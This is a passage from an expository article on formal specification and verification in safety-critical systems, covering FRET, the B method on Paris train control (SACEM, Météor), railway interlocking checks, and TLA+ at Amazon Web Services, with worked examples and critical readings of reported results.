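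It can also be difficult to connect the requirements to the actual system. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) review four of their projects in *Adventures in FRET and Specification*. They report struggling to attach the generated checks to the engine controller's design model, apparently because of its size. For a robot arm that grasps spent rocket stages, they wrote monitors by hand from the FRETISH requirements and ran them in simulation and on the physical test bed, which exposed bugs in the requirements. FRETISH also cannot express "for every sensor", and 21 of the 142 requirements for a lung ventilator were never translated into it.

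### Readable, consistent and still wrong

Structured English makes it easier to get people to use a formal tool. GE's ASSERT tool has its own version, and in *Towards Development of Complete and Conflict-Free Requirements*, Moitra, Siu and colleagues doubt that they could have persuaded managers with a language full of logical symbols. One avionics project ended up with 1,002 requirements. But structured English may not help people judge a specification. In experiments by Siu, Leahy and Mann, translating the formulas into English did not raise accuracy.

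Tools can do part of the judging. Moitra and colleagues give an example with a pressure sensor that has two channels. One requirement is to report a fault if the channels differ by at least 15 and the sensor's status is OK. Another is to report no fault if they differ by at most 15. ASSERT prints a counterexample where the difference is exactly 15. Once the engineer changes "at least" to "more than", it prints another, where the difference is above 15 and the status isn't OK, so neither requirement applies. The engineer adds a third requirement for that case, and ASSERT then reports that the set is complete, but it doesn't check whether 15 is a suitable threshold.

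People still have to supply much of the content, as the dressing robot shows. Chakraborty and colleagues turned 146 English requirements into 117 distinct FRETISH ones, with about ten hours of help from an expert on robot dressing. "Timely" corrective action became action within 30 seconds, and detecting potential collisions with "high accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9. The expert based such numbers on laboratory experience. The collision requirement now lets the robot miss one potential collision in ten, whereas the English version gave no figure.

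FRET can check whether any system could satisfy a set of requirements together, and here it found a conflict. Under one requirement, the robot had to confirm an ambiguous or risky command immediately. Under two others, it had to use several ways of communicating before confirming, if speech was incomplete or the room was noisy. Chakraborty and colleagues propose replacing the first with a requirement to use several ways of communicating before confirming an ambiguous or risky command. But in FRET, "before" doesn't require the later event to happen, so a robot that never confirms anything would satisfy the new requirement.

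## Train control software in Paris, from SACEM to Météor

Engineers who use FRET still have to connect its requirements to the software by other means. Train control engineers in Paris gradually made that connection in the 1980s and 1990s, first by proving facts about existing code and eventually by generating code from a formal specification. People still had to compare the specification with the requirements in ordinary language.

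### SACEM, where the specification came last

SACEM is a train protection system on line A of the RER, the regional express network. GEC Alsthom led the consortium that built it for RATP, the Paris transport authority, and SNCF, the national railway. The operators wanted to run a train every 2 minutes instead of every 2 minutes 30 seconds so that they would not have to build another line. A computer on each train compares the train's speed and position with a safety curve and applies the emergency brake if the train goes beyond the curve. According to Craigen and colleagues, SACEM was the first French railway system in which software had a safety-critical role.

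Pierre Chapront of GEC Alsthom worried that nobody could test the software exhaustively. Around 1980 he came across Tony Hoare's method of assertions. An engineer writes down what must be true before a procedure runs (the precondition) and what must be true afterwards (the postcondition), then proves that if the precondition holds, the postcondition will hold after the code runs. For a procedure that looks up the speed limit, the precondition might be that the train's position is known, and the postcondition that the answer is no higher than any limit on that stretch of track. The engineers proved 132 procedures this way. They found bugs, some safety-critical, but described the method as very cumbersome.

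These proofs couldn't show that the assertions were the right ones. The engineers had three sets of proven software and didn't know whether they were consistent. The certification authorities asked for a check of the postconditions, so a team of ten, including people from RATP and SNCF, respecified the safety-critical modules in B, a formal method that Jean-Raymond Abrial was developing. The team worked down from the system's main functions while others worked up from the assertions, ignoring the procedure bodies, until the two descriptions were close enough to compare.

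There were no tools for B yet, so people did this by hand and found 15 to 20 differences. Dehbonei and Mejia (1994), in *Formal development of software in railways safety critical systems*, report from GEC Alsthom that the postconditions derived from the B text were "more adequate and more complete" than the earlier ones. Neither they nor Craigen and colleagues describe the differences, so some may have been harmless.

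According to Blanc and Ordioni (2019), in *HLL Tutorial by RATP*, the formal work on SACEM exposed more than ten unsafe scenarios, which engineers corrected before the system entered full service in 1989. Bonvoisin (2016), in *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP*, adds that test campaigns had missed the safety bugs, and that nobody had detected any unsafe behaviour in 26 years of operation. But this record isn't due to the formal work alone. RATP also checked 600 operational scenarios and found many errors in the specifications through testing, especially in how the system should behave when equipment fails. Proof and respecification took 54% of the validation effort, and testing took the rest.

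### Who could read the formal text

RATP had to approve SACEM, so its staff read the specifications to judge whether they were complete. They considered the formal ones well structured and trustworthy, and thought the formality helped keep them coherent. But RATP had to train ten people to monitor projects that used formal methods. Craigen and colleagues interviewed only one person from RATP, alongside four from GEC Alsthom.

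The TCAS II reviewers had a ten-minute tutorial and a notation redesigned in response to their complaints. In Paris, the readers did most of the adapting. RATP did ask for animation, which means running a specification step by step to see how it behaves, and GEC Alsthom was working on this in 1992. Communication with users had gone well while the engineers were writing the specification, but by then the project was well advanced.

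After SACEM, GEC Alsthom divided the work so that its safety specialists didn't have to write B. They analysed which states could lead to a failure and described the safety constraints informally, and the design team then rewrote those constraints as mathematics. The company also built a tool that printed B in standard mathematical notation, and another that showed where each name occurred. Both tools help people who already know set theory, but not a signalling engineer who doesn't know what the symbols mean. Neither Craigen and colleagues nor Dehbonei and Mejia mention an untrained signalling engineer reading the B text.

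### The B method on a small machine

A specification in B consists of modules called abstract machines. Each has variables, an invariant and operations that change the variables. The machine below, written in slightly simplified notation, controls an emergency brake. Its invariant is a safety requirement that Dehbonei and Mejia use as an example.

```
MACHINE Brake
VARIABLES   speed, limit, brake
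INVARIANT   speed > limit ⇒ brake = TRUE
START       speed := 0, limit := 0, brake := FALSE
OPERATIONS
  new_speed(s):  speed := s
                 if s > limit then brake := TRUE
                 else brake := TRUE or FALSE
  new_limit(m):  limit := m
```

The symbol ⇒ means "implies", and := gives a variable a new value. The invariant requires the brake to be on whenever the train is above the speed limit. If the train is not speeding, *new_speed* allows the brake to be either on or off. B permits such open choices at this stage because the designers are describing what the system may do, and can decide the details later.

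A tool then generates proof obligations, also called lemmas, which are the statements somebody has to prove for the design to be correct. The first is that the invariant holds at the start, which is true because 0 is not greater than 0. There is also an obligation for each operation: if the invariant holds before it, it must hold afterwards. The operation *new_speed* passes, since it turns on the brake whenever *s* is above the limit. For *new_limit*, the obligation is

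(speed > limit ⇒ brake = TRUE) ⇒ (speed > m ⇒ brake = TRUE)

Suppose a train is doing 70 where the limit is 80, with its brake off, and enters a section where the limit is 60. The obligation's left side is then true and its right side is false, so it can't be proved. The designer had allowed for the train speeding up but not for a drop in the limit. Giving *new_limit* a similar rule fixes this. The rule turns on the brake if *speed* is above *m* and otherwise leaves the choice open.

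The next step is refinement, in which the designers replace the abstract machine with a more detailed one. They have to remove the open choices, because a computer needs a definite instruction. Suppose they decide that the brake stays as it was if the train is not speeding. The new version of *new_speed* is

speed := s; if s > limit then brake := TRUE

and it comes with a new obligation, that it never does anything the abstract version ruled out. This is true, since leaving the brake alone results in TRUE or FALSE and the abstract version allowed both. Refinement can also change the data. For example, Dehbonei and Mejia turn a set into a linked list, so that adding an object to the set becomes inserting it into the list if it isn't already there.

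After enough refinement, the text is so close to a program that a tool can translate it into Ada, a programming language common in safety-critical systems. If the translator and the compiler work correctly, the proofs show that the running code conforms to the abstract machine. Programmers at Amazon, by contrast, write their code separately from their TLA+ designs.

With both operations repaired and refined, every obligation can be proved. But nothing releases the brake, so the first time the train goes too fast, it stops forever. As with the cars at the pedestrian crossing, nobody wrote down the requirement that the train be able to move again.

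### Météor

RATP paid for the development of Atelier B, an industrial toolset for the B method. It then required Matra Transport International to use B for the train protection software of Météor, the driverless metro line 14, which opened in 1998. The software's most demanding task was to keep trains apart, including trains that had drivers and no automatic equipment. Trackside computers divide the line into virtual blocks. In each cycle they work out which blocks might contain a train and give every automatic train a point it must not pass.

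Boulanger and Gallardo (2000), in *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software*, count 1,150 B components with about 115,000 lines. ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues (2026), in *A History of Formal Methods in Railways*, compare the proofs with those for a later project, the shuttle at Roissy airport:

| | Météor | Roissy shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of B | 115,000 | 183,000 |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,610 |
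| Share proved manually | 8.1% | 3.3% |

Engineers had to prove about 2,250 lemmas themselves for Météor, but only about 1,440 for the larger Roissy model. The tools proved the rest automatically. Neither project ran unit tests on the safety-critical components, because the proofs replaced those tests.

Both manufacturers restricted what their engineers could write. GEC Alsthom's translation rules excluded pointers, floating-point numbers and memory allocated while the program runs. Matra's in-house B Method Book restricted the language further. Such rules make some things harder to express, but they also make the modules resemble each other. A reviewer who has understood one module can understand the next more easily, and the automatic prover has fewer new kinds of formula to handle.

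Matra also required a model to reach 90% automatic proof before its engineers could start on the implementation. For a system of Météor's size, each percentage point that the prover leaves unproved adds 278 lemmas for people to deal with. Some of those lemmas may be false. Dehbonei and Mejia treat any obligation that can't be proved as a sign of a possible error, like the one in *new_limit*. Finding such an error before anyone has refined the model saves work, because a change to the invariant can affect the proofs at every level below it.

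The engineers also had to justify their trust in the prover, which nobody had developed formally. According to Lecomte's *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2009), outside experts examined the prover, and a second prover checked most of its mathematical rules. A committee proved the remaining rules by hand, and another small program checked the second prover. Lecomte also reports that RATP had about as many people checking the process and its documents as the contractor had writing software.

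### Comparing the model with the requirements

All of this work concerned the step from the abstract model to the code, so it couldn't catch a requirement the engineers had misunderstood when writing the model. Matra's engineers said that comparing the abstract model with the natural-language requirements was the most important and most complicated validation task.

Some requirements are easy to compare with their formal versions for anyone who knows the symbols. For example, CLEARSY's *How to Model System Properties in a Software Formal Model* (2024) includes the requirement "Only inactive sequences can be added to the active sequences execution queue". An engineer could write this in B as the condition *s* ∉ *active* ("*s* is not in the set of active sequences") on the operation that adds a sequence *s*.

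Lecomte, who works at CLEARSY, the company behind Atelier B, found that most requirements are harder than this. They contain technical language that someone must spell out, and a sentence of two or three lines can become a full page of logic. Comparing the logic with the original sentence takes specialists, is very prone to human error, and requires extensive simulation of the whole system as a further check.

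Questions of this kind come up even in the tiny brake machine. When the front of a train leaves a slow section, the rear is still in it, so *limit* could mean either the limit at the front of the train or the lowest limit anywhere along its length. An engineer who knows how trains behave on curves and points might see that the difference matters, but the machine has only a variable called *limit*, and every proof works with either meaning.

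RATP made its own comparison, independently of Matra. Its validation team started from the functional specification and the software requirements, the same documents Matra had used for its model. For each function, the team wrote a critical analysis and a list of safety properties. Some properties excluded situations that must never arise, such as a target point beyond another train. The team then modelled the functions itself, as state machines in the ASA+ language, and checked the properties on these models.

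The team also ran more than 5,000 tests on the real equipment, connected to a simulated railway, and used its models to determine the correct results. Nobody had to judge the B text by reading it alongside the prose requirements. If Matra and RATP had understood a requirement differently, the software and RATP's model could produce different results in a test. The tests were less likely to reveal a requirement that both teams had misread in the same way or that was missing from the documents. The critical analysis of each function was the best chance to notice such problems.

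### Four hundred criticisms and no bugs

Boulanger and Gallardo report that RATP's validation produced 400 safety criticisms of the specifications and revealed 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software, over three versions in three applications. Matra's engineers corrected all the safety-critical anomalies before the final release. The 400 criticisms are the best evidence from Météor that people found problems in specifications. But these specifications were in ordinary language, and Boulanger and Gallardo don't separate the problems the team noticed while reading from those it noticed while building models.

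Lecomte writes that nobody detected any bugs in the same software after the proofs, whether in functional validation, integration, on-site tests or operation. This is hard to reconcile with the 110 anomalies. RATP may have found them before the proofs were finished, or in code and track data outside the B model. Lecomte may also be counting only departures from the specification as bugs. If so, his claim does not rule out serious errors in the specification itself.

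The record in service is clearer. Bonvoisin writes that the software has never needed modification since the line opened, and Lecomte notes that it was still at version 1.0 in 2009. That is impressive for the system that keeps driverless trains apart, although operators can leave a minor flaw unfixed if changing certified software is expensive. The record can't be credited to B alone, because the software had gone through RATP's 5,000 tests as well as Matra's proofs.

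Proven software has failed elsewhere because of its specification. Lecomte mentions an automatic pilot for a metro that couldn't stop a train at a platform. In another case, engineers had proved a model of a USB device correct, but an animation showed that the model didn't follow the USB protocol because one of its conditions was too strict. The proof couldn't detect this error. CLEARSY's *Formal Methods for Safety Critical Systems* (2024) lists other things that can go wrong in such a system, including faulty hardware, a wrong description of the environment and wrong operating procedures.

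Lecomte's team tried to make validation easier when it built a controller for platform doors on line 13. The experts who had to check the specification were "unable to read and understand formal models", so the team used a tool to generate a natural-language description from the B text. The tool relied on the engineers' names and comments, which Lecomte warns can contain mistakes. An expert might then approve a sentence that doesn't match the formula behind it. Animation avoids this problem because the expert watches what the model does, but it covers only some behaviours.

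### From one line to more than a hundred

Siemens, which had taken over Matra's business, and Alstom were the only signalling suppliers using B in the early 2000s. European competition rules prevented RATP from insisting on B in its tenders, so it had to accept other methods too. RATP eventually returned to its approach with SACEM, proving properties of code that suppliers had already written.

RATP calls this approach PERF. A translator turns the supplier's code into a formal model. RATP's engineers write down the safety requirements and their assumptions about the environment, and a prover looks for counterexamples. Bonvoisin reports that every use of PERF revealed unsafe bugs that earlier validation had missed, and that replacing validation tests with this kind of proof reduced the validation workload by about 25%. The claim about every use deserves some caution, because Bonvoisin ran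 the department responsible for safety at RATP, which developed PERF.

B has also spread beyond line 14. Blanc and Ordioni report 190,000 to 515,000 lines of B for each of five systems on Paris metro lines 1, 3, 5, 9 and 14. Siemens used the method for the Canarsie line in New York, where trains with and without the new equipment share tracks. Its team concluded that the total cost, including certification, was lower than with conventional development. ter Beek and colleagues report that Alstom's Urbalis 400, which also uses B, now runs on more than 100 lines worldwide. Outside the railways, industrial use of B for software has declined, partly because it takes expertise and the proofs are expensive. Lecomte co-wrote that history, so it isn't an outsider's assessment.

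Engineers have also begun to use proof for the comparison Matra had to make by hand. Event-B, an extension of B, describes a whole system, including trains, track and people, rather than just its software. For Urbalis 400, the original B proofs had established that the software met its specification, but not that its algorithm kept trains safe. CLEARSY, Alstom and researchers in Düsseldorf built Event-B models that connect the actual positions of trains with the protected zones the software calculates. They could then check by proof whether the algorithm met safety goals for the railway.

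People can judge a requirement like "trains never collide" more easily than a page of logic about virtual blocks. But the proofs depend on assumptions about the rest of the system. When CLEARSY modelled the Flushing line in New York, it had to state its assumptions about each subsystem and tell those responsible for that subsystem. For RATP's Octys train control system, CLEARSY's engineers wrote an informal safety argument before formalising each property, and the formalisation often exposed gaps or unstated assumptions.

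## Railway interlockings and the control tables signalling engineers already use

For each new train control system in Paris, engineers had to write safety requirements and check that they were the right ones. Interlockings, the systems that control points and signals at stations and junctions, are an easier case because railways had agreed on the safety rules for them long before anyone wrote those rules in formal logic.

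An interlocking stops trains from getting conflicting routes. In *Formal Methods for Industrial Critical Systems*, ter Beek, Fantechi and Gnesi (2025) describe the usual sequence, in which the interlocking locks everything movable along a route, shows a proceed signal, and releases the route once the train has passed. A control table lists what each route needs.

### Two routes and one missing letter

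Suppose two lines merge into a single platform track. A train from the north waits at signal S1, then runs through track section A into section J. A train from the south waits at S2, then runs through B into J. Section J contains the points, the movable rails that connect one line or the other to the platform.

| Route | Signal | Points | Sections that must be free |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | S1 | north | A, J |
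| South | S2 | south | B, J |

The interlocking follows the same rules at every station. It moves points only while their section is free, meaning that no train is in it and no route has locked it. It sets a route only if the points are in the listed position and all the listed sections are free. It then locks those sections and clears the signal.

The safety property is also the same everywhere. For any two routes *r* and *s*,

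conflict(r, s) → ¬(active(r) ∧ active(s))

With the table above, whichever route the signaller requests first locks J, so the interlocking refuses the other. Now suppose that an engineer leaves J out of the row for South. A model checker could print this counterexample:

| Step | Points | Section J | Active routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | south | free | none |
| Signaller requests South | south | free | South |
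| Signaller requests North | north | locked | South and North |

South locks only B, so the interlocking can still move the points. Both trains now have a proceed signal into J, and the southern one will reach points that are set the wrong way. If the signaller requests North first, North locks J, the points can't move, and the interlocking rejects the request for South. A tester who tried only that order would conclude that the table was correct.

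The checker finds this error only if it identifies conflicting routes from the track plan, which shows both routes running through J. If it used the faulty table instead, North and South would have no section in common, so they wouldn't count as conflicting and the property would hold.

In *Towards the verification of a generic interlocking logic*, Cimatti, Griggio and Redondi (2024) prove a property like this for all stations at once. They work with the company that manages the Italian rail network, whose signalling engineers write the generic rules in a restricted natural language. One rule might be "Check that all the track segments of the routes are in a free state." Software then translates the rules into diagrams and executable code. The aim is for the language to be understandable without training in formal languages, but that is not a measured result.

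The proof needs one extra fact, that a route is never active while one of its sections is free. Without it, the prover has to cover an impossible situation in which North is active but J is free, and the rules would then allow South to become active as well. A model checker found this fact in less than a second, though on a highly simplified station. An earlier attempt to check the generated code for a single real station had failed because the model was too large. The proof also defines conflicting routes using the same lists of sections that the routes lock, so it can't detect that J is missing from a list, and somebody still has to check the data for each station.

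### Checking 26 British interlockings

Solid State Interlocking (SSI), which dates from the 1980s, is the predominant technology for computer-based interlockings on British main lines. Its core software is the same everywhere, and engineers write the rules for each site in a special language. They call the result data, although it looks more like a program. Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues (2021) developed a tool called SafeCap to check this data and report on it in *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs*.

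SafeCap checks 55 signalling principles, such as the rule that points may move only when the track sections over them are clear. It doesn't try to prove that trains never collide, which Iliasov and colleagues consider "almost hopeless" because drivers sometimes pass red signals and some trains have to share a platform or couple together. Domain experts had already worked out the principles and published them in standards. The argument that they are the right ones rests on expert review and two centuries of running trains.

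This handles much of the validation that was difficult for Météor, where engineers had to compare pages of B with new requirements in prose. The principles vary between regions and change over time. People still have to translate them correctly, but they can agree on a translation once and reuse it at many stations. For each principle, Iliasov and colleagues first agreed on a semi-formal sentence and then wrote the formula. The sentence for the points is roughly "for every set of points commanded to a new position, all the sections over it are proved clear".

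As in the B method, SafeCap treats each principle as an invariant and tries to prove that every possible change of state preserves it. An interlocking may have around 2²⁰⁰⁰ reachable states, far too many to explore, but SafeCap needs only one proof for each combination of principle and possible change. The largest of three recent projects had 190 routes and needed about 6.2 million proofs, which took 265 seconds. SafeCap fails to prove some true statements, though fewer than one in 10,000. In a project of that size, this could still mean up to about 600 false alarms.

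The team had used SafeCap on 26 interlockings. Six were trials on data with known errors, some of them planted, and SafeCap consistently found these in minutes, where manual checking or testing would have taken weeks. The other 20 were live projects. The reported violations fell into four groups:

| Group | What it means |
|---|---|
| Errors | The data needs correcting |
| Vulnerabilities | The problem can't occur now, but a change to apparently unrelated data could make it possible |
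| Intentional violations | The railway wants an exception, for example so that one train can couple to another |
| False positives | Nothing is wrong |

Iliasov and colleagues don't give the number in each group, so the live projects could have contained many real errors or hardly any.

An experienced signalling engineer, not SafeCap, interprets the results, classifies the violations and selects the counterexamples for the final report. The report shows each problem as a passage of the site's data next to part of the track plan, so the engineer never has to read a formula. But the engineer needs to know how interlockings work. For example, some sets of points always move together, and to save processing power the data may test only the last stretch of route that locks them. This looks like a missing test to anyone who doesn't know that trains release the earlier stretches first.

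The tool compares the data with an independent source, the track plan, as in the example with section J. Turning the plan into a mathematical model is the only stage that isn't automated, and most British plans exist only as PDFs or drawing files. The result also depends on the equipment being wired correctly and being where the plan shows it. In 2021 SafeCap supplemented the manual checks and tests, and its developers were still working on the safety case for replacing some of them.

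### Diagrams for a European standard

An interlocking also has to exchange messages with trackside equipment. EULYNX, a group of European infrastructure managers, is standardising the interfaces between them so that railways can combine components from different suppliers. Suppliers and railways in different countries therefore have to understand the specifications in the same way.

EULYNX writes its requirements as diagrams in SysML, a graphical language for describing systems. EULYNX's *Interpretation rules for model-based requirements* (2022) is a 60-page guide for readers who have to implement the requirements but don't know SysML in detail. The requirements have the form

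s AND C ⇒ r

where *s* is a stimulus, *C* a condition on the system's state and *r* a response. If the interlocking commands a set of points to move and they aren't already in position, for example, the response might be to start the motor. Doing nothing also counts as a response, which forces the writer to decide when the equipment should stay silent.

*The 4SECURail Formal Methods Demonstrator*, by Mazzanti and Belli, points out that SysML has no generally accepted, rigorous semantics, even though the diagrams look precise. Before a tool can prove anything about a diagram, somebody has to settle exactly what it means. This was one of the tasks of FormaSig, a project that ran from 2019 to 2023, funded by the Dutch and German infrastructure managers, ProRail and DB Netze. *A Formalisation of SysML State Machines in mCRL2*, a paper by the project's researchers, gives a mathematical meaning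 to the part of SysML that EULYNX uses. This let the researchers translate the diagrams into mCRL2, a language with its own model checker.

*A Case in Point* (2023) applies this to the interface for points. The researchers found counterexamples to some of the safety requirements, and these requirements hold only under fairness assumptions. Such assumptions rule out behaviours in which an event, such as a message arriving, remains possible forever but never happens. A tool can show that a requirement depends on a fairness assumption, but an engineer has to judge whether the assumption holds for real equipment.

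The researchers also generated tests from the same model and ran them on another party's software simulator. The simulator's results differed from the model's in several places. One difference came from a fault in the simulator, and the rest were false alarms caused by the test set-up.

Engineers at DB Netz manually converted the EULYNX diagrams to UML-B, a graphical front end for Event-B. According to *Formal Verification of EULYNX Models Using Event-B and RODIN* (2021), the conversion exposed two data type mismatches in the points interface. In one, the interlocking sends text where the receiver expects true or false.

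Mazzanti and Belli had a similar experience with a different standard, which covers handing over a train between two radio control centres. They started from requirements in ordinary language and drew simple state machines, leaving out details such as how the timers work. These drawings were enough to clear up duplications and ambiguities in the text before any model checking. The project went through about 53 versions of the model and took seven person-months. The researchers also rewrote the requirements in ordinary language to match the model, which is useful for people who won't read the model.

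Familiar diagrams can also help engineers discuss a formal model. *Models for formal methods and tools* (ter Beek, 2025) describes translating industrial partners' diagrams of a signalling system into the language of the model checker UPPAAL. The partners understood the result more easily because it resembled their own state machines. The researchers had to ask them what some of the original diagrams meant, particularly where timing was involved.

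EULYNX relies on tests to check whether products meet its standard. Blazic and Benameur (2026), in *Conformance Testing for products compliant to SP TACS/EULYNX specifications*, describe how laboratories run standard test cases on the real equipment. Each sequence diagram, which shows one exchange of messages, has at least one test, but the tests currently cover only one variation of each diagram. The interlocking itself is out of scope. If a laboratory and a supplier interpret the specification differently and disagree about how serious a deviation is, the procedure requires them to involve the EULYNX consortium or the railway buying the equipment.

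### What railway engineers think of the tools

*Systematic Evaluation and Usability Analysis of Formal Tools for Railway System Design* (Ferrari, Mazzanti and colleagues, 2021) compares 13 formal tools on 33 features. The researchers also showed seven of the tools to nine railway practitioners, who all worked for the same supplier and had never used formal methods. In a three-hour meeting, the researchers demonstrated each tool for 15 minutes, using models of a train-spacing system that the practitioners already knew. After each demonstration, the practitioners rated ten statements, such as "I found the tool unnecessarily complex". The ratings give a score out of 100, where 39 is poor, 52 is OK and 73 is good.

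| Tool | Score |
|---|---|
| Simulink | 76.39 |
| ProB | 62.22 |
| UPPAAL | 61.67 |
| UMC | 57.22 |
| SPIN | 56.94 |
| Atelier B | 45.56 |
| nuXmv | 36.67 |
| Average | 56.67 |

Simulink, a graphical tool with strong simulation features, was the clear winner. SPIN has only a limited graphical interface but still scored higher than Atelier B, apparently because the practitioners found its C-like language familiar. Atelier B scored below "OK" even though engineers had used it to build the software for line 14.

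Ferrari and colleagues conclude that usability may not be a strong barrier to adoption, and that poor integration with existing development processes matters more. Only Simulink, for instance, could trace requirements through to the models. But the practitioners never operated a tool, and nobody tested whether they had understood the models. Ferrari and colleagues defend this design by arguing that specialists usually run such tools, while railway engineers need only follow the models and the results. That makes it more important to measure comprehension, but the scores record only first impressions. The researchers also left the readability of the notation and the learning curve out of their 33 features because they couldn't assess them objectively enough. In *Specification of formal development demonstrator*, Mazzanti (2020) cites an industry survey in which the learning curve was one of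 the main obstacles, along with uncertainty about costs and benefits.

The rest of the railway literature offers little stronger evidence. In *Formal Methods in Railways*, Ferrari and ter Beek classified 328 papers published between 1989 and 2020. Of these, 40% dealt with interlockings and only 24% involved industry. Examples made up 41% of the papers, experience reports 38%, and full case studies 1.5%, or about five papers. They call for controlled experiments on how easily people learn formal methods, and ter Beek repeated the call in 2025.

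## TLA+ and P at Amazon Web Services

Starting in 2011, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, wrote formal specifications of the systems they designed themselves, whereas in the railway projects specialists usually wrote the logic and signalling engineers judged the results. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) describes the first three years.

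AWS services such as S3, which stores files, and DynamoDB, a database, keep copies of customers' data on many machines. Machines crash and messages get lost, so the designers have to make sure no combination of these failures destroys data.

### Two workers and a lock

The engineers chose TLA+, a specification language that Leslie Lamport developed in the 1990s. A TLA+ specification consists of variables and of actions that change them. Suppose two workers edit the same file, and a lock is supposed to stop them from editing at the same time. In slightly simplified notation, the design is:

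```
Init     ==  lock = "free" /\ at[1] = "idle" /\ at[2] = "idle"

Ask(p)   ==  at[p] = "idle"    /\ at[p]' = "waiting"
Take(p)  ==  at[p] = "waiting" /\ lock = "free"
                               /\ lock' = "held" /\ at[p]' = "editing"
Leave(p) ==  at[p] = "editing" /\ lock' = "free" /\ at[p]' = "idle"

Next     ==  for some worker p: Ask(p) or Take(p) or Leave(p)
```

The symbol `==` means "is defined as", `/\` means "and", and a prime marks a variable's value after the step. So *Take(p)* is possible if worker *p* is waiting and the lock is free, and afterwards the lock is held and *p* is editing. Anything an action doesn't mention stays the same.

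The properties are formulas in the same language:

```
OnlyOne  ==  [] ~(at[1] = "editing" /\ at[2] = "editing")
Served   ==  for each worker p: at[p] = "waiting" ~> at[p] = "editing"
```

Here [] means "always" (G in LTL), ~ means "not", and a ~> b means that whenever a is true, b is true then or later. *OnlyOne* is a safety property, which limits what the system may do. *Served* is a liveness property, which requires something to happen eventually.

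The TLA+ model checker, TLC, starts from *Init* and tries every possible action in every state it reaches. This design has only eight reachable states, and *OnlyOne* holds in all of them.

Now suppose a programmer splits *Take* into two steps, so that a worker first looks at the lock and then takes it. The difference is easiest to see in PlusCal, a second language that looks more like a program and that a tool translates into TLA+. In PlusCal, everything from one label to the next happens as a single step. The correct version has one label:

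```
take:  await lock = "free"; lock := "held";
```

The faulty version has two:

```
look:  await lock = "free";
take:  lock := "held";
```

TLC would report that *OnlyOne* is violated and print a trace like this one, where "ready" means that a worker has seen a free lock:

| Step | Lock | Worker 1 | Worker 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | free | idle | idle |
| Worker 1 asks | free | waiting | idle |
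| Worker 2 asks | free | waiting | waiting |
| Worker 1 looks | free | ready | waiting |
| Worker 2 looks | free | ready | ready |
| Worker 1 takes the lock | held | editing | ready |
| Worker 2 takes the lock | held | editing | editing |

*Served* fails even in the correct version. In one counterexample, worker 2 waits forever while worker 1 keeps taking the lock, leaving and asking again. The designer can add fairness assumptions, as in the EULYNX points interface, but here they would say that every worker eventually stops editing and that a worker who keeps getting chances to take the lock eventually takes it. Whether the second assumption is realistic depends on how the real lock chooses between workers. The designer can instead change the algorithm. In Lamport's *A Simple Example*, each process gives the turn to the other before it waits, so neither can overtake the other forever.

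### Ten systems

By 2014, seven AWS teams had used TLA+ on ten systems. Newcombe and colleagues give details of six components:

| System | Component | Lines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | Low-level network algorithm | 804 (PlusCal) | Two bugs, and more in proposed optimisations |
| S3 | Background redistribution of data | 645 (PlusCal) | One bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB | Replication and group membership | 939 (TLA+) | Three bugs, some with traces of 35 steps |
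| EBS (virtual disks) | Volume management | 102 (PlusCal) | Three bugs |
| Internal lock manager | Lock-free data structure | 223 (PlusCal) | More confidence, but a missed liveness bug |
| Internal lock manager | Replication and reconfiguration | 318 (TLA+) | One bug, and a verified optimisation |

The engineers missed the liveness bug in the lock manager because they hadn't checked liveness. Apart from that omission, the properties were probably easier to get right than those in the avionics or train control projects. One of the paper's examples is that the system must never lose or corrupt committed data. This property fits on one line, and nobody who works on a storage service would dispute it.

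The engineers also had to describe the environment, including network errors, disk errors, crashes and the actions of human operators, because TLC can only combine events that somebody has written down. Lamport's *Industrial Use of TLA⁺* quotes an Intel report that only one design bug reached silicon in the areas the verification team had covered. The team had accepted an unfounded claim that the affected logic would never interact with certain protocols.

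### The DynamoDB bug

Tim Rath designed the part of DynamoDB that replicates data and handles failures. Before he tried TLA+, he had run the code on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages, and had stress-tested it for long periods on real hardware. He had also found several bugs in early versions by writing detailed informal proofs that the design was correct.

Rath then learned TLA+ and wrote a detailed specification in a couple of weeks. He ran TLC on a cluster of ten machines. TLC found no errors in a small but complicated part of the algorithm. In the broader algorithm, it found that DynamoDB could lose data if certain failures and recoveries happened in a particular order while other work was going on. The shortest trace showing the bug had 35 high-level steps. Extensive design and code reviews had missed it, as had testing.

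Rath is convinced that more reviewing and testing would not have found the bug. Even if only two things could happen at each step, there would be about 34 billion sequences of 35 steps, and a reviewer would have to think of the one that triggers it.

Newcombe and colleagues argue that such a sequence is likely enough to matter, because AWS had already observed many combinations of events that were at least as complicated. S3 was regularly handling 1.1 million requests per second at the time. At that rate, an error that occurs once in a trillion requests would happen about every ten days.

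TLC later found two more serious bugs in other algorithms. Rath fixed all three, and TLC then verified the result. TLC explores a model with a fixed number of machines, so this didn't prove the design correct for systems of every size, but Rath considered the model large enough to give very high confidence. When he later designed a way to move data between data centres, he added it to the existing specification, and TLC found a bug in that design too.

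A bug found in a model can also occur in the real system, as in a story Lamport passes on about the search engine Elasticsearch. An engineer found a bug with a TLA+ model in March, before anyone had run into it, and the developers fixed it in April. Later, a user still running the old version reported a bizarre failure that exactly matched the one in the model.

### A reviewed fix that failed

Bogdan Munteanu, who worked on S3, wrote his first specification for an algorithm with a known bug. Several design and code reviews had missed the bug, which surfaced only after months of testing. Munteanu spent two weeks learning TLA+ and writing the specification, and TLC found the bug in a few seconds.

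Munteanu's team had already designed and reviewed a fix. When he added it to the specification, TLC found a different sequence of steps that led to the same problem. The reviewers had missed it even though they knew what kind of failure to look for. The team then proposed a stronger fix, which TLC verified.

Jason Gustafson had a similar experience with Kafka, a system for passing messages between programs. According to Lamport, Gustafson found four cases that could have led to data loss, and his first attempt to fix them had a subtle bug.

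### What people found

In these cases, the designers wrote the specifications and chose the properties, and the model checker found the bugs. But people also noticed problems while writing the specifications. Munteanu's second specification revealed no bugs, but writing it exposed several important ambiguities in the algorithm's documentation. Gustafson noticed some of the four cases he called "dubious optimizations" while comparing the model with the code. Chris Newcombe turned a colleague's prose design into TLA+ and came to understand the design well enough to propose a major optimisation.

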